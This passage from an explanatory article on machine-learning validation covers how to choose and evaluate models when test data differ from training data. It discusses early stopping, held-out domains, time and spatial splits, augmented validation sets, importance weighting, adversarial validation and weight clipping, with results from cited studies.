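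In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) studied this second problem on 26 tabular data sets and two image collections, with validation and test data from the same pool. Networks usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that penalises confident mistakes heavily. A few such mistakes can raise the average validation loss while accuracy is still improving, so the two may be best at different epochs.

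They used each criterion in two ways. In the first, training ran to its full length and the criterion then picked a checkpoint. In the second, the criterion also ended training after 20 epochs without improvement. They measured how far the chosen checkpoint's test score fell below the best test score in the full run, as a fraction of that best score. The table gives the shortfall that only 5% of runs exceeded, for networks trained with cross-entropy on tabular data. The goal was a high macro-F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms and gives every class equal weight. C-Loss is a loss that caps the penalty for any single example.

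| Validation criterion | Checkpoint picked after full training | Criterion also ends training |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 17% | 43% |
| C-Loss | 22% | 39% |
| Cross-entropy | 31% | 34% |

Macro-F1, the target metric, was the best criterion for ranking finished checkpoints but the worst for deciding when to stop training. This is probably because it changes only when a predicted label changes. On a small validation set it can stay level for 20 epochs while the network is still improving, and the stopping rule counts a tie as no improvement.

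The image results were different. For networks trained with cross-entropy and judged by accuracy, monitoring accuracy gave a shortfall of 2% after full training and 3% when accuracy also determined when to stop. Monitoring cross-entropy gave 18% in both cases. No criterion was best in every case. The shortfalls are somewhat exaggerated because the best test score in a run of up to 20,000 epochs is partly luck, especially when the test set has only about a hundred examples.

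Some of the damage comes from ending training rather than from ranking the checkpoints. Developers can avoid that part by training for longer than the validation score suggests and saving checkpoints along the way, though this takes more computing time and storage. They can then choose a later checkpoint if they get better evidence about the target, which would have gained up to 22 points in the experiments of Sakai and colleagues.

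## How can a validation split be built to resemble the test data?

Developers often know something about how the target data will differ from the pool, for example that the data will come from new patients, later months or places that nobody has surveyed. The validation data they hold out should differ from the training data in the same way and by about the same amount. The subject-wise split described earlier follows this principle, because a diagnostic tool will be used on people who were not in its training data.

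Holding out a whole hospital or a whole year also takes useful data away from training. Suppose a developer trains a model f′ without the held-out data, measures its risk on the distribution D of the designed validation set, and then retrains on the whole pool to get the model f that people will use. The error in the validation score has two parts:

> R_T(f) − R_D(f′) = [R_T(f) − R_T(f′)] + [R_T(f′) − R_D(f′)]

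The first bracket is the effect of the withheld data. It is usually negative because extra data normally lowers the risk, so it makes the validation score too pessimistic. The second bracket is the mismatch bias with D in place of S. It is positive if the designed shift is too mild and negative if it is too harsh. Skipping the retraining makes the first bracket zero but leaves people using the weaker model.

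### Holding out whole domains

A *domain* is a set of data collected under the same conditions, such as the images from one hospital or one camera. Researchers in *domain generalisation* train models on several domains and test them on another that played no part in training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared three ways of choosing a model for this task:

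- **Pooled validation** holds out a random part of every training domain and combines the parts. This assumes that the target resembles the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out** trains one model per training domain, each time leaving that domain out and measuring accuracy on it. The developer averages these accuracies, picks the settings with the best average and retrains on all the training domains. This assumes that the training and target domains are random draws from one larger population of domains.
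- **Oracle selection** uses labelled data from the target domain.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" argues that choosing hyperparameters is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and that a training method for unseen domains is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its hyperparameters. To test this, the researchers built DomainBed, a testbed with seven image datasets, and trained 45,900 networks. Each search tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, and they repeated the whole study three times. The table gives standard training's average accuracy on the unseen domain, in percent.

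| Image collection | Pooled validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| VLCS (four photo collections) | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| PACS (photos, art, cartoons, sketches) | 85.7 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 47.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
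| Average | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |

Leave-one-domain-out validation resembles the real task more closely, but it never beat pooled validation for standard training. Most of the 3.2-point gap comes from Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label changes from domain to domain, and without that dataset the gap is about 0.8 points. The oracle figures are not a strict upper limit, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed the oracle only one evaluation per setting and no early stopping. This may be why it scored slightly lower on Office-Home. On the wildlife cameras, though, the oracle was 5.5 points ahead of pooled validation, so better settings existed that neither pooled nor leave-one-domain-out validation found.

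*WILDS* reached a different result in the same year. It permanently set aside some domains for validation. In the wildlife-camera task, for example, it used 243 cameras for training, 32 others for validation and a further 48 for testing. For six tasks, it compared settings chosen on these shifted validation sets with settings chosen on held-out data from the training domains. The shifted sets gave better target results on tumour detection (70.3% accuracy against 65.8%), wildlife (a macro-F1 of 31.0 against 29.8) and satellite images (32.8% against 31.9% in the worst region). Results on the other three tasks were equal.

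The tumour result is the only large difference, and it is a little under two standard errors because accuracy varied so much between random seeds. Choosing settings on the shifted set also lowered accuracy at the training hospitals from 98.7% to 93.2%. The comparison favours the shifted set because both options used the same training data, although a developer who validated on the pool could have added the 32 validation cameras to the training set.

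The WILDS paper suggests that the number of domains explains much of its disagreement with DomainBed. Several WILDS tasks have hundreds or thousands of domains, so the validation domains are a fair sample of those the model will be tested on. DomainBed's datasets have a handful of very different domains, and accuracy on cartoons may be a poor predictor of accuracy on photographs. The tumour task does not fit this explanation well, because it has only five hospitals and showed the largest gain.

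Results from the same five hospitals show how far a single held-out domain can mislead. WILDS trained models on three hospitals, validated them on a fourth and tested them on the fifth, chosen because its images looked the most distinctive. It compared standard training with three methods meant to make models robust across domains. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over ten random seeds.

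| Training method | Training hospitals | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.2 | 84.9 | 70.3 |
| Group DRO | 93.7 | 85.5 | 68.4 |
| IRM | 91.6 | 86.2 | 64.2 |
| CORAL | 95.4 | 86.2 | 59.5 |

For standard training, the score at the validation hospital was more realistic than the score at the training hospitals, but it was still nearly 15 points too high. The validation scores also put the methods in nearly the reverse of their order at the test hospital. The differences between methods at the validation hospital are small enough to be chance, so they don't show which method is better. The differences at the test hospital are much larger.

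Using more validation domains helps, but estimates from 32 cameras were still inaccurate. For standard training, the validation cameras underestimated average accuracy (62.7%, against 71.6% on the test cameras) and overestimated macro-F1 (37.4, against 31.0). The designers attribute this partly to the mix of animals, which differs between cameras, and to the share of empty pictures, which happened to be smaller on the validation cameras.

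### Does a better rule for held-out domains help?

Leave-one-domain-out might fail because developers use its scores crudely. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, designed a more careful rule and tested it on data that had played no part in its design. The rule works in three steps:

1. Score 64 settings by pooled validation and keep the best 16.
2. For each of the 16, leave out each training domain in turn. Take the average accuracy on the left-out domains and subtract the standard deviation between them, so that settings with uneven results lose points.
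3. Choose the setting with the highest result and retrain on all the training domains.

Zaveri developed the rule using target results from two image collections, and finalised it before using two others, wildlife camera images and images of car interiors. These last two have 14 target domains in total. On average, the rule beat pooled validation by 0.10 percentage points (95% interval −0.69 to +0.96). It did better on five domains and worse on nine, with a largest gain of 2.7 points and a largest loss of 4.3.

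In all 14 cases, the rule picked a setting with a better leave-one-domain-out score than pooled validation's choice, as Zaveri intended, but target accuracy improved in only five. When the new setting had ranked second to eighth in pooled validation, target accuracy rose in five cases and fell in three. When it had ranked ninth to sixteenth, target accuracy fell in all six. This pattern appeared only after the test, so a rule based on it would need to be confirmed on new data.

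Zaveri suggests several possible reasons but cannot separate their effects. The shifts between the training domains may not resemble the shift to the target. Scores on single domains are noisy, which adds to the optimistic bias from selection. Each inner model also trains on fewer domains than the final model (two instead of three in most of these collections), and the best settings for two domains may not be the best for three. This last reason corresponds to the first bracket of the formula above.

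When Zaveri repeated the final training for one setting with different random seeds, target accuracy typically had a standard deviation of 2.3 points on the wildlife cameras and 1.2 on the car interiors. An average gain of 0.10 points would be hard to detect against that noise, and the interval is still consistent with a modest benefit or a modest harm. The experiments also used a single pretrained network and very short training runs, so longer training might change the result.

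A rule for choosing models can itself be overfitted. Zaveri tried nine alternatives to plain pooled validation on all four collections, repeatedly choosing the rule that did best on three and applying it to the fourth. The chosen rules did worse than pooled validation by 0.43 points on average, mostly because of a loss of 1.9 points on one collection. None of the nine met the standard Zaveri had set for further testing.

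An earlier experiment in the same paper better shows the *level* of the scores. Zaveri searched for good settings on PACS and on a set of product reviews, using either pooled validation or a stricter score that averages the mean accuracy over the left-out domains with the accuracy on the worst of them.

| Data | Pooled score of the chosen settings | Their target accuracy | Stricter score of the chosen settings | Their target accuracy |
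|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 94.4% | 73.5% | 65.6% | 73.4% |
| Product reviews | 87.7% | 83.1% | 79.5% | 82.7% |

Pooled validation overstated the target accuracy by 21 points on PACS, and the stricter score understated it by 8. On the reviews, pooled validation was 5 points too high and the stricter score 3 points too low. The stricter score is pessimistic partly by design, since it counts the worst domain heavily. The two scores led to models of almost the same quality, though on the reviews the models chosen by the stricter score were slightly worse in nine of ten repeats. Held-out domains seem more useful for estimating how low target accuracy might fall than for choosing between candidates. They also take more compute, since with three training domains every candidate needs three training runs, while pooled validation needs one.

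### Splits by time

For data that drift over time, the obvious design is to train on earlier data and validate on later data. Most benchmarks for tabular data (data that fit in a spreadsheet) do not allow this. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 popular datasets and found 53 that probably drift over time and have no other flaws, but only 15 came with timestamps. The researchers therefore assembled eight industrial datasets with timestamps, on subjects such as loan defaults, grocery deliveries and the weather.

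Rubachev and colleagues built three time-ordered splits and three shuffled splits of the same sizes for each dataset, and trained four kinds of model with 15 random seeds per split. Scores were generally worse on the time-ordered test sets and varied more between seeds. The ranking of the models also changed. XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, had a clear lead on several shuffled test sets that shrank on the time-ordered ones. They suspect that XGBoost is less robust to drift, or that it benefits from the leakage that shuffling allows, since a shuffled training set contains examples from the same days as the test set.

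This is good evidence for ordering the *test* set by time. Rubachev and colleagues also ordered the validation set by time, training on the oldest data and validating on the slice just before the test period, but this turned out to be a poor choice. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept the same datasets and test periods but split the earlier data into training and validation sets at random. Across 11 methods, the resulting models did better on the test data by an average of 2.17% than those built with the time-ordered split.

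Suppose a company has data for January to December and will use its model from January to March of the next year. The usual time split trains on January to September and validates on October to December. It has two defects:

- **Training lag.** The three most recent months, which probably resemble the coming ones most, go into the validation set. The model never trains on them, so its newest training example is three months old when people start to use it.
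- **Validation bias.** The validation examples come up to three months after the last training example, and the target examples come three to six months after it. The validation step is therefore too short, and training may stop at a point that suits the near future better than the further one.

Cai and Ye measured the effects of training lag and validation bias separately. With the validation and test sets fixed, moving the training data closer to the test period improved performance by 1.62%, averaged over three models. With the training and test sets fixed, choosing a validation set whose distance from the training data was closer to the test set's improved performance by 0.59%, so training lag had the larger effect here. The gain from moving the training data closer was largest (2.19%) for a model that predicts by looking up similar training examples, which makes sense because such a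 model needs recent examples.

Cai and Ye's own design puts the validation set at the beginning of the period. In the example, the company would validate on January to March and train on April to December. The training data then run up to the moment of use, and the gap between validation and training can match the gap between training and target. The design works only if the data change about as much going backwards in time as going forwards. Cai and Ye checked this by measuring how much the data differed between days, and found that days separated by equal intervals differed by similar amounts, with weekly and yearly cycles on top. When both designs had the same lag, placing the validation set before the training data gave models 0.91% worse than placing it after them, a smaller loss than the 1.62% gained by removing the lag.

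| How the earlier data are divided | Average performance, compared with the usual time split | Average standard deviation of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +2.17% | +153.81% |
| Validation set first, training data up to the test period | +2.18% | +16.69% |

The two designs gave equally good models on average, but the results were far less stable with the random split. Its standard deviation was higher by more than 600% for one tree-based method, but by under 2% for three of the neural networks. This instability is a greater risk for a team that trains and deploys a single XGBoost model than for a team that trains a plain network.

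Cai and Ye's results concern the quality of the models, not whether a random split gives an accurate estimate of later performance. The shuffled test sets in TabReD suggest that it does not. A developer may therefore need one split for choosing a model and another for reporting its score. Cai and Ye also found that, with random validation, the ranking of model types moved back towards the ranking on older benchmarks, so part of the change that Rubachev and colleagues attributed to industrial data may have come from how they validated their models.

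The developer can also remove the lag by retraining on the full year after choosing the settings. This leaves no held-out data for early stopping, so they have to fix the number of epochs in advance.

A random or reversed time split can also leak information through the labels. In finance, the label is often whether the share price rose over the next ten days, so a training example from three days before the validation period has a label that depends on prices inside that period. *Purged cross-validation*, which Marcos López de Prado set out in the textbook *Advances in Financial Machine Learning* (2018), deletes every training example whose label period overlaps the validation period. It also drops examples from a short stretch after the validation period, called an embargo, because information persists in markets for a while. With ten-day labels, the purge removes about ten days of training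 data before each validation block. A longer purge would bring back the training lag without removing more overlap.

### Splits by distance

Ecologists have argued over the same problem with spatial data. They measure the mass of the trees in some forest plots, train a model to predict it from satellite and climate data, and use the model to map the rest of the forest. Nearby plots resemble each other, so a random split can leak information between neighbours, as it does between records of one patient.

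Ploton and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, compared random and spatially separated validation using an inventory of 11.8 million trees in central Africa. Under random validation, their model appeared to explain more than half of the variation in forest biomass. When they kept validation plots well away from training plots, it explained almost none. They concluded that published biomass maps can disagree strongly despite good validation scores because the scores don't account for the similarity between neighbouring locations.

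Wadoux and colleagues (2021) replied with *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. A map's accuracy is its average accuracy over all the places on the map, and many of those places are close to a measured plot. Testing only at distant places therefore measures accuracy on a harder task. In their numerical experiment on biomass mapping, random cross-validation had a smaller bias than spatial cross-validation. Random cross-validation did poorly when the plots were strongly clustered, but spatial cross-validation did worse. Wadoux and colleagues recommend measuring a fresh random sample of places across the whole map, which avoids the problem but requires more fieldwork.

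The disagreement between the two papers is less about statistics than about how the model will be used. If plots are scattered evenly over the region to be mapped, most predictions are for places near a plot, and a random split leaves validation plots about as far from the training plots as those places are. If the plots sit in a few clusters and the map covers the land between them, or a neighbouring country, a random split leaves validation plots far too close to the training plots. The relevant quantity is the distance from each place on the map to the nearest training plot.

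Milà and colleagues (2022) proposed a procedure called *nearest neighbour distance matching*. It first measures the distance from every place on the map to its nearest plot. Then it holds out one plot at a time and removes some of that plot's neighbours from the training set, until the distances from held-out plots to their nearest training plots have the same distribution as the distances measured in the first step. In their simulations, ordinary leave-one-out validation understated the error when the model had to extrapolate, and a version with a fixed exclusion zone overstated it when the plots covered the map well. The distance-matched version was reliable in both situations.

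The method directly applies the principle that the steps should be equally long, and it can give a random split, a harsh spatial split or something in between. It needs a known prediction area. It also matches only geographical distance, although two places 20 kilometres apart can be alike on a plain and quite different on a mountainside.

### Validation images altered on purpose

All of these designs need a varied pool, such as one that spans several hospitals or years. A developer with data from one source has no comparable variety to hold out. Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum (2024), in *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization*, create it artificially by applying *augmentations*, automatic changes that leave an image's subject recognisable, to the held-out images. They used a software library of 76 augmentations, sorted into ten groups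 by type, and altered every image once per group. The resulting validation set is ten times as large and covers many conditions that the pool lacks.

Developers also like to use augmentations in training, because they make models more robust. If the same kinds appear in both places, the validation set no longer contains anything new. Efthymiadis and colleagues therefore split the groups themselves:

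1. Train with half of the groups and validate on images altered by the other half.
2. Swap the halves and repeat.
3. Average the two validation scores and choose the best method or setting.
4. Train the final model with all the groups.

When validation and training alterations were not kept separate, validation scores were too high for the methods that had trained on the validation alterations. For example, the published method ACVC trained on some of these alterations, and its validation score overstated its test performance.

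They tested the approach on seven combinations of dataset and network, training more than 4,500 models. Choosing the method and learning rate on the altered images, rather than on unaltered pool images, raised accuracy on unseen domains by an average of 15.4% in relative terms. The resulting accuracy was more than 98% of that achieved by oracle selection. Among previously published methods, the ordinary validation score had a weak negative correlation with test accuracy, so selecting by that score would have ruled out most of the methods that worked. On PACS, where the networks trained on photographs and were tested on paintings, cartoons and sketches, selection on the altered images raised test accuracy by 22.2 percentage points.

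The gains were much smaller for tuning a single setting. Choosing only the learning rate on altered images improved accuracy by 1.0 point (1.6% in relative terms), and choosing how much weight to give to object outlines in training improved it by 2.3 points (3.9%). The large gain from method selection depends on the candidates being very different. On PACS with an older network, plain training reached 43% on the unseen domains and the best variant reached 61%, while nearly every candidate did well on ordinary photographs. Telling those two apart with a validation set is easier than choosing between two good models.

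The unseen domains in several of these tests also favour the method. Going from photographs to sketches or paintings changes texture and colour but keeps shape, much as image filters do. The tests also included tumour images from other hospitals and photographs taken in other surroundings, so the evidence goes beyond changes of style. But filters cannot turn images of one patient population into images of another, or change how a hospital defines pneumonia. Artificially altering the inputs simulates covariate shift but does not test the effect of concept shift.

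### Shifts that nobody foresaw

Every design in this section uses only the pool and the developer's beliefs about the target. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, prove that no selection rule limited to this information can be best for every possible target. Suppose two checkpoints predict different labels for an input x. One possible target consists entirely of x with the first checkpoint's label, and another consists entirely of x with the second checkpoint's label. The pool is the same in both cases, so any rule makes the same choice in both, and that choice is wrong in one of them. Choosing at random does not help, because the odds would also be the same in both cases.

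Those targets are artificial, and Liu and colleagues point out that selection on pool data can still work when the shift has some structure. A designed split relies on a guess about that structure. For example, holding out hospitals helps a developer estimate how well a model will perform at new hospitals, but not how well it will perform if the existing hospitals later change scanners.

A developer can also overestimate how hard the target data will be. In the earlier worked example, Model A is better when 10% of the target cases are hard, as in the pool, and Model B is better when half are. If the developer fears a harder target and builds a validation set in which half the cases are hard, but the target turns out to match the pool, the developer will choose B even though A is better for that target.

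That mistake adds 0.7 points to the error rate in use, while the opposite one, trusting the pool when half the target cases are hard, adds 8.5. Making the validation set too hard does less harm here because B is only slightly worse than A on the easy cases. However, under the earlier rule of releasing no model with an error rate above 10%, the harsh validation set would block the release of both models, although either would have met the limit in use.

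## Can the validation data be reweighted to stand in for the test data?

Developers can often replace some of the guesswork in a designed split with evidence, because they usually have unlabelled target inputs long before they have the labels. A hospital, for example, may have an archive of unlabelled scans. Its developers can compare these scans with the pool to find which kinds of input the validation set has too few of, then give validation examples of those kinds more weight in the average.

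### The weighted score

In *importance-weighted cross-validation*, the method that Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller proposed in 2007, the developer multiplies each validation loss by the importance weight of its input and then averages:

> V_w(f) = (1/K) · Σ w(xᵢ) · ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

The proof that this estimates the target risk takes one line. Write L(x) for the model's expected loss on input x. Then

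> E[V_w(f)] = Σₓ p_S(x) · [p_T(x) / p_S(x)] · L(x) = Σₓ p_T(x) · L(x) = R_T(f)

The pool density cancels, which leaves an average over the target. (For continuous inputs, the sums become integrals.) The derivation assumes that L(x) is the same in the pool and the target, which is covariate shift. It also assumes that the pool density is above zero wherever the target density is, because otherwise the cancellation fails, and that the developer knows w(x) exactly.

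The expected value of the leave-one-out score is the target risk of a model trained on n − 1 examples rather than n, which is why Sugiyama and colleagues call it "almost unbiased". The proof does not assume a particular loss, type of model or training method. Unlike earlier corrections for covariate shift, this one works for classification.

They tested it on a regression problem where the true curve is a wave, sin(πx)/(πx), and the model is a straight line, which cannot follow the wave everywhere. The 150 pool inputs are centred at 1 with standard deviation 0.5, and the target inputs at 2 with standard deviation 0.25, so the best line for the pool fits the target poorly. In training, each example is weighted by w(x)^λ, and the setting to choose is λ, which ranges from 0 (ignore the shift) to 1 (correct for it fully). A second test used a two-class problem with 500 points. The table gives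 average target errors over 1,000 repetitions.

| How the developer chooses λ | Squared error, regression | Error rate, classification |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-validation | 0.356 | 13.2% |
| Importance-weighted cross-validation | 0.077 | 10.8% |
| True target error (oracle selection) | 0.069 | 9.0% |

The results barely changed when the researchers estimated the two densities from data instead of using the true ones. That was a favourable case, with one or two inputs that followed normal distributions or mixtures of them.

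The gains were smaller on real data. Brain-computer interfaces read a person's intended movement from EEG signals, which drift between recording sessions. Sugiyama and colleagues trained classifiers on one session and tested them on a later one, using unlabelled signals from the first half of the later session to estimate the weights. Over 14 data sets from five people, weighted cross-validation chose a better λ than ordinary cross-validation on three and an equally good one on the other eleven. The three improvements were 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points on 112 test trials each, a difference of a trial or two. Within each person's data, weighting tended to help more when the signals had drifted further.

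### What a weighted example is worth

In the earlier example, a hard case has a weight of 5 and an easy case has a weight of 5/9. In a typical validation set of 1,000 cases, Model A gets 18 of the 900 easy cases and 40 of the 100 hard cases wrong. Its weighted error is (18 × 5/9 + 40 × 5) / 1,000 = 21%, which is its target error. Model B's weighted error is 12.5%, so the developer now picks the right model.

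The cost is precision, because a hundred hard cases now carry half of the total weight. The usual measure of this cost is the *effective sample size*:

> K_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / 2,778 = 360, so the weighted set is equivalent to about 360 unweighted examples. The formula does not account for the losses and can overstate this number. Model A makes most of its mistakes on the heavily weighted cases, and its weighted score has a standard error of 3.1 points, the same as a score from about 170 labelled target examples. The unweighted estimate had a standard error of 0.7 points but was 15 points too low. Weighting is well justified for choosing a model, because it raises the chance that 1,000 validation examples rank model B first from about a quarter to about 99%.

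By the same formula, the 150 points in the toy regression are equivalent to only about ten. Weighting still led to a good choice of λ there, presumably because a bad λ was so much worse than a good one.

### Estimating the weights with a classifier

Nobody hands the developer w(x). Sugiyama and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each set of inputs and divided one by the other, which works poorly for images or text. The more common method is to train a classifier to tell pool inputs from target inputs. If η(x) is the probability it gives that x came from the target, and the classifier saw n_S pool inputs and n_T target inputs, then

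> w(x) = (n_S / n_T) · η(x) / (1 − η(x))

Suppose the developer has 10,000 pool inputs and 2,000 target inputs from the example. Each set contains 1,000 hard cases, so a hard case is equally likely to have come from either, and η = 0.5. The odds are 1, and the weight is (10,000/2,000) × 1 = 5. There are 9,000 easy cases in the pool and 1,000 in the target, so η = 0.1, the odds are 1/9 and the weight is 5/9. The developer can calculate these weights without estimating densities or labelling target examples.

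The formula needs accurate probabilities, not just correct classifications. If the true probability is 99% and the classifier gives 99.9%, the weight comes out about ten times too large. *KMM-CP* (2026) warns that classifier-based weights are sensitive to such miscalibration and vary a lot when pool and target barely overlap. It instead uses *kernel mean matching*, which directly chooses weights so that a large family of functions of the input have similar averages over the weighted pool and the target.

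### Adversarial validation

Competitors in data-science contests use the same classifier more informally and call this *adversarial validation*. They get labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs, and they want a validation score that predicts their place on the leaderboard.

The classifier can first be used to check whether the two sets differ. FastML's *Adversarial validation, part one*, a 2016 blog post, applies this check to a contest about bank customers. The classifier's AUC was about 0.50, so it could not tell the sets apart, and ordinary validation scores were reasonably close to those on the final leaderboard. Two models with validation AUCs of 0.58 and 0.75 scored 0.61 and 0.74 there.

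FastML's *Adversarial validation, part two* describes a contest with financial data, where the classifier's AUC was 0.87. Adding products of features to a simple model clearly improved its score under ordinary validation but made almost no difference on the leaderboard. The post sorts the training examples by their probability of being test examples and uses the top 5,000 as the validation set. On this set the simple model had the better loss (0.6922 against 0.6958), and the final leaderboard gave almost the same figures (0.6916 and 0.6954). The post compares only two models, and the difference between them is small, so the result illustrates the idea rather than testing it.

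A validation set made of only the most target-like examples can misrepresent the target. In the easy and hard example, these are all hard cases, so the set would put A's error at 40% and B's at 20%, when the true figures are 21% and 12.5%. Using them for validation also removes the most useful examples from the training set.

Pan, Pham and colleagues (2020) tested the idea at Uber on seven contest data sets in *Adversarial Validation Approach to Concept Drift Problem in User Targeting Automation Systems*, where "concept drift" means a change in the inputs. On one set, the classifier could not separate training from test inputs, and nothing they tried changed the result. On the other six, its AUC was between 98% and 100%, and a validation set matched to the test inputs gave models with a test AUC 0.2 to 2.4 points lower than an ordinary random one did. Using the odds as training weights was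 worse still, by 1.7 to 4.5 points.

If a classifier separates pool examples from target examples with an AUC near 100%, almost no pool example looks like a target example, so there is little to match or reweight. Deleting the features that distinguished the two groups did help, raising test AUC by 1.2% to 5.5% in relative terms. But one version of this deletion cut the test AUC on one data set from 64% to 52%, so the deleted features can carry information that the model needs.

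*Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) reports a similar case, in which a classifier could distinguish training from test data with an AUC of 0.97. Compared with ignoring the shift, weighting the training examples gave worse results, while training on only the 75% of examples most like the test data gave slightly better ones.

### Shifts in many variables

Weighting fails when the validation and test sets are easy to tell apart because an accurate estimate then needs too many validation examples. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that in a fairly general setting the number needed is about e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the test distribution from the validation distribution, a standard measure of how different two distributions are.

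When features are independent, their contributions to D add up, so reweighting can require many examples in high dimensions even if each feature shifts only slightly. Suppose each feature is normally distributed and its mean shifts by half a standard deviation between the validation and test data, which is barely visible on a plot. Each feature then adds 1/8 to D. With 10 features, D is 1.25 and a handful of examples is enough. With 100 features, D is 12.5 and about 270,000 examples are needed.

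The weights can also be hard to estimate. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) finds that the classifier method usually works when D is below about 20 but is often severely inaccurate above that. It calls the second case a "density chasm", in which an exponential increase in data reduces the error only linearly. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) shows the method failing completely on two narrow one-dimensional bell curves. A classifier can separate two sets perfectly without estimating the odds accurately.

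Both papers estimate the weights more accurately, one by multiplying the ratios along a chain of intermediate distributions and the other by training a single multi-class classifier. But reweighting needs on the order of e^D validation examples, which is nearly 500 million at D = 20, so a developer runs out of examples long before the classifier stops working. More accurate estimates don't remove this limit, because it applies even to the exact weights.

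Recent work has moved towards leaving variables out of the weights, because many of the variables that shift have no effect on the label, and weighting for them adds noise without removing any bias. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) derives the size of this effect for a simple model. Each irrelevant feature that shifts multiplies the leading term of the error from weighting on raw inputs by 1 + τ²/3, where τ measures the size of its shift. Ten such features with τ = 1 would multiply it by about 18. Weights computed from a learned summary that keeps only the relevant feature avoid this factor.

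*Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) found the same effect in data on students' mathematics scores. Two of the variables indicated which population a student belonged to but did not help predict the score. With raw weights from all the variables, the model's intervals covered the true value only 38% of the time. Compressing the variables and trimming extreme weights raised this to 72%, but the paper still concludes that, under a moderate shift, weighting added more variance than the bias it removed. The paper used the weights in training, where a flexible model can often cope with covariate shift without them, but an unweighted validation score does not adjust for the shift.

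### Small samples and skewed scores

An unbiased estimate can still be wrong in the same direction most of the time. Suppose hard cases make up only 1% of the pool but half of the target, so each hard case has a weight of 50, and the validation set has 100 examples. In about two thirds of such sets, Model A gets no hard case wrong and its weighted error comes out near 1%. In the other third, it gets at least one wrong, and each of these mistakes adds 50 percentage points. The average over all sets is 21%, but hardly any set gives an estimate close to that.

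*Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) measures this skewness on a problem with one input, where the pool covers a narrower range than the target. Kouw and Loog drew 10,000 validation sets of each size. With two examples per set, about twice as many sets gave a risk below the average as above it, and most of them led to a regularisation setting that was too high. With 32 or more examples, the effect almost disappeared. Kouw and Loog expect problems with more inputs to need more data, and point out that the direction reverses when the pool is wider than the target.

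A developer can detect this problem in advance from the weights. If a few examples carry most of the weight, or the effective sample size is in the tens, the weighted score depends mostly on chance, however large K is.

### Inputs the pool lacks, and labels that change

Weighting cannot make up for examples the pool lacks. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove that when part of the target lies where the pool has no data, the weighted risk is too low for every model, provided the loss is always above zero. This happens because the sum omits the missing region. If 20% of target patients are of a kind absent from the pool, the weighted score counts the losses of the other 80% and treats the missing 20% as having zero loss.

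They illustrate this with four squares on a plane, each holding points of one class. The pool covers the two squares on the left, and the target covers all four. In one version the right-hand squares follow the same rule as the left, and in the other the rule is reversed. The pool is the same in both versions and its points get a weight of 1/2, so nothing computed from the pool can distinguish the two versions. But a model that extends the left-hand rule is right on all of the target in the first version and on only half of it in the second.

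The missing region does show up in the true weights, because their average over the pool equals the share of the target that the pool covers. Here that average would be 0.8 instead of 1. Many developers rescale the weights to average 1, which hides the gap and amounts to assuming that the missing cases are about as hard as the others. The weighted interval method that Lawal and colleagues tested avoids this assumption and mostly gives no answer.

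The weights cannot correct for concept shift because they depend only on inputs. If the new hospital defines pneumonia differently, the weighted score estimates how well the model would do there under the old definition. Label shift is easier to correct. Sugiyama and colleagues note that the same proof works with w = P_T(y) / P_S(y), the ratio of class frequencies, although the developer has to know how common each class is in the target.

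### Clipping, flattening and control variates

The simplest fix for large weights is to cap them at some value B. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, study an example that shows why the benefit can outweigh the added bias. Suppose 1% of the target falls in a region that holds only one in a million pool examples. The weight there is about 10,000, and the effective sample size drops to about 1% of K, or about 100 for 10,000 validation examples. Yet ignoring the region would change an error rate by at most about one percentage point.

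Because no loss exceeds 1, the bias from clipping is at most the average amount cut off, E_S[max(w − B, 0)]. True weights average 1, so this amount equals 1 minus the average clipped weight, which a developer can estimate without labels. In the easy and hard example, a cap of 3 lowers the average weight to 0.8. Model A's score falls from 21% to 13%, and its standard error falls from 3.1 points to 1.9. A's target error is therefore at most 13% + 20% = 33%, apart from sampling error. Model B's clipped score is 8.5%, so the two models are still ranked correctly.

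Wang and Goel apply the cap while fitting the weight function, rather than afterwards. Without a cap, a flexible estimator can overfit the sample by assigning enormous weights to a region that happens to contain target inputs but no pool inputs. They warn that cross-validation is unreliable for choosing the cap, because a few large weights dominate the score being minimised. Their theory covers weights that the developer has to estimate and that may have no upper limit. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the earlier theory assumes the density ratio is either bounded or known exactly.

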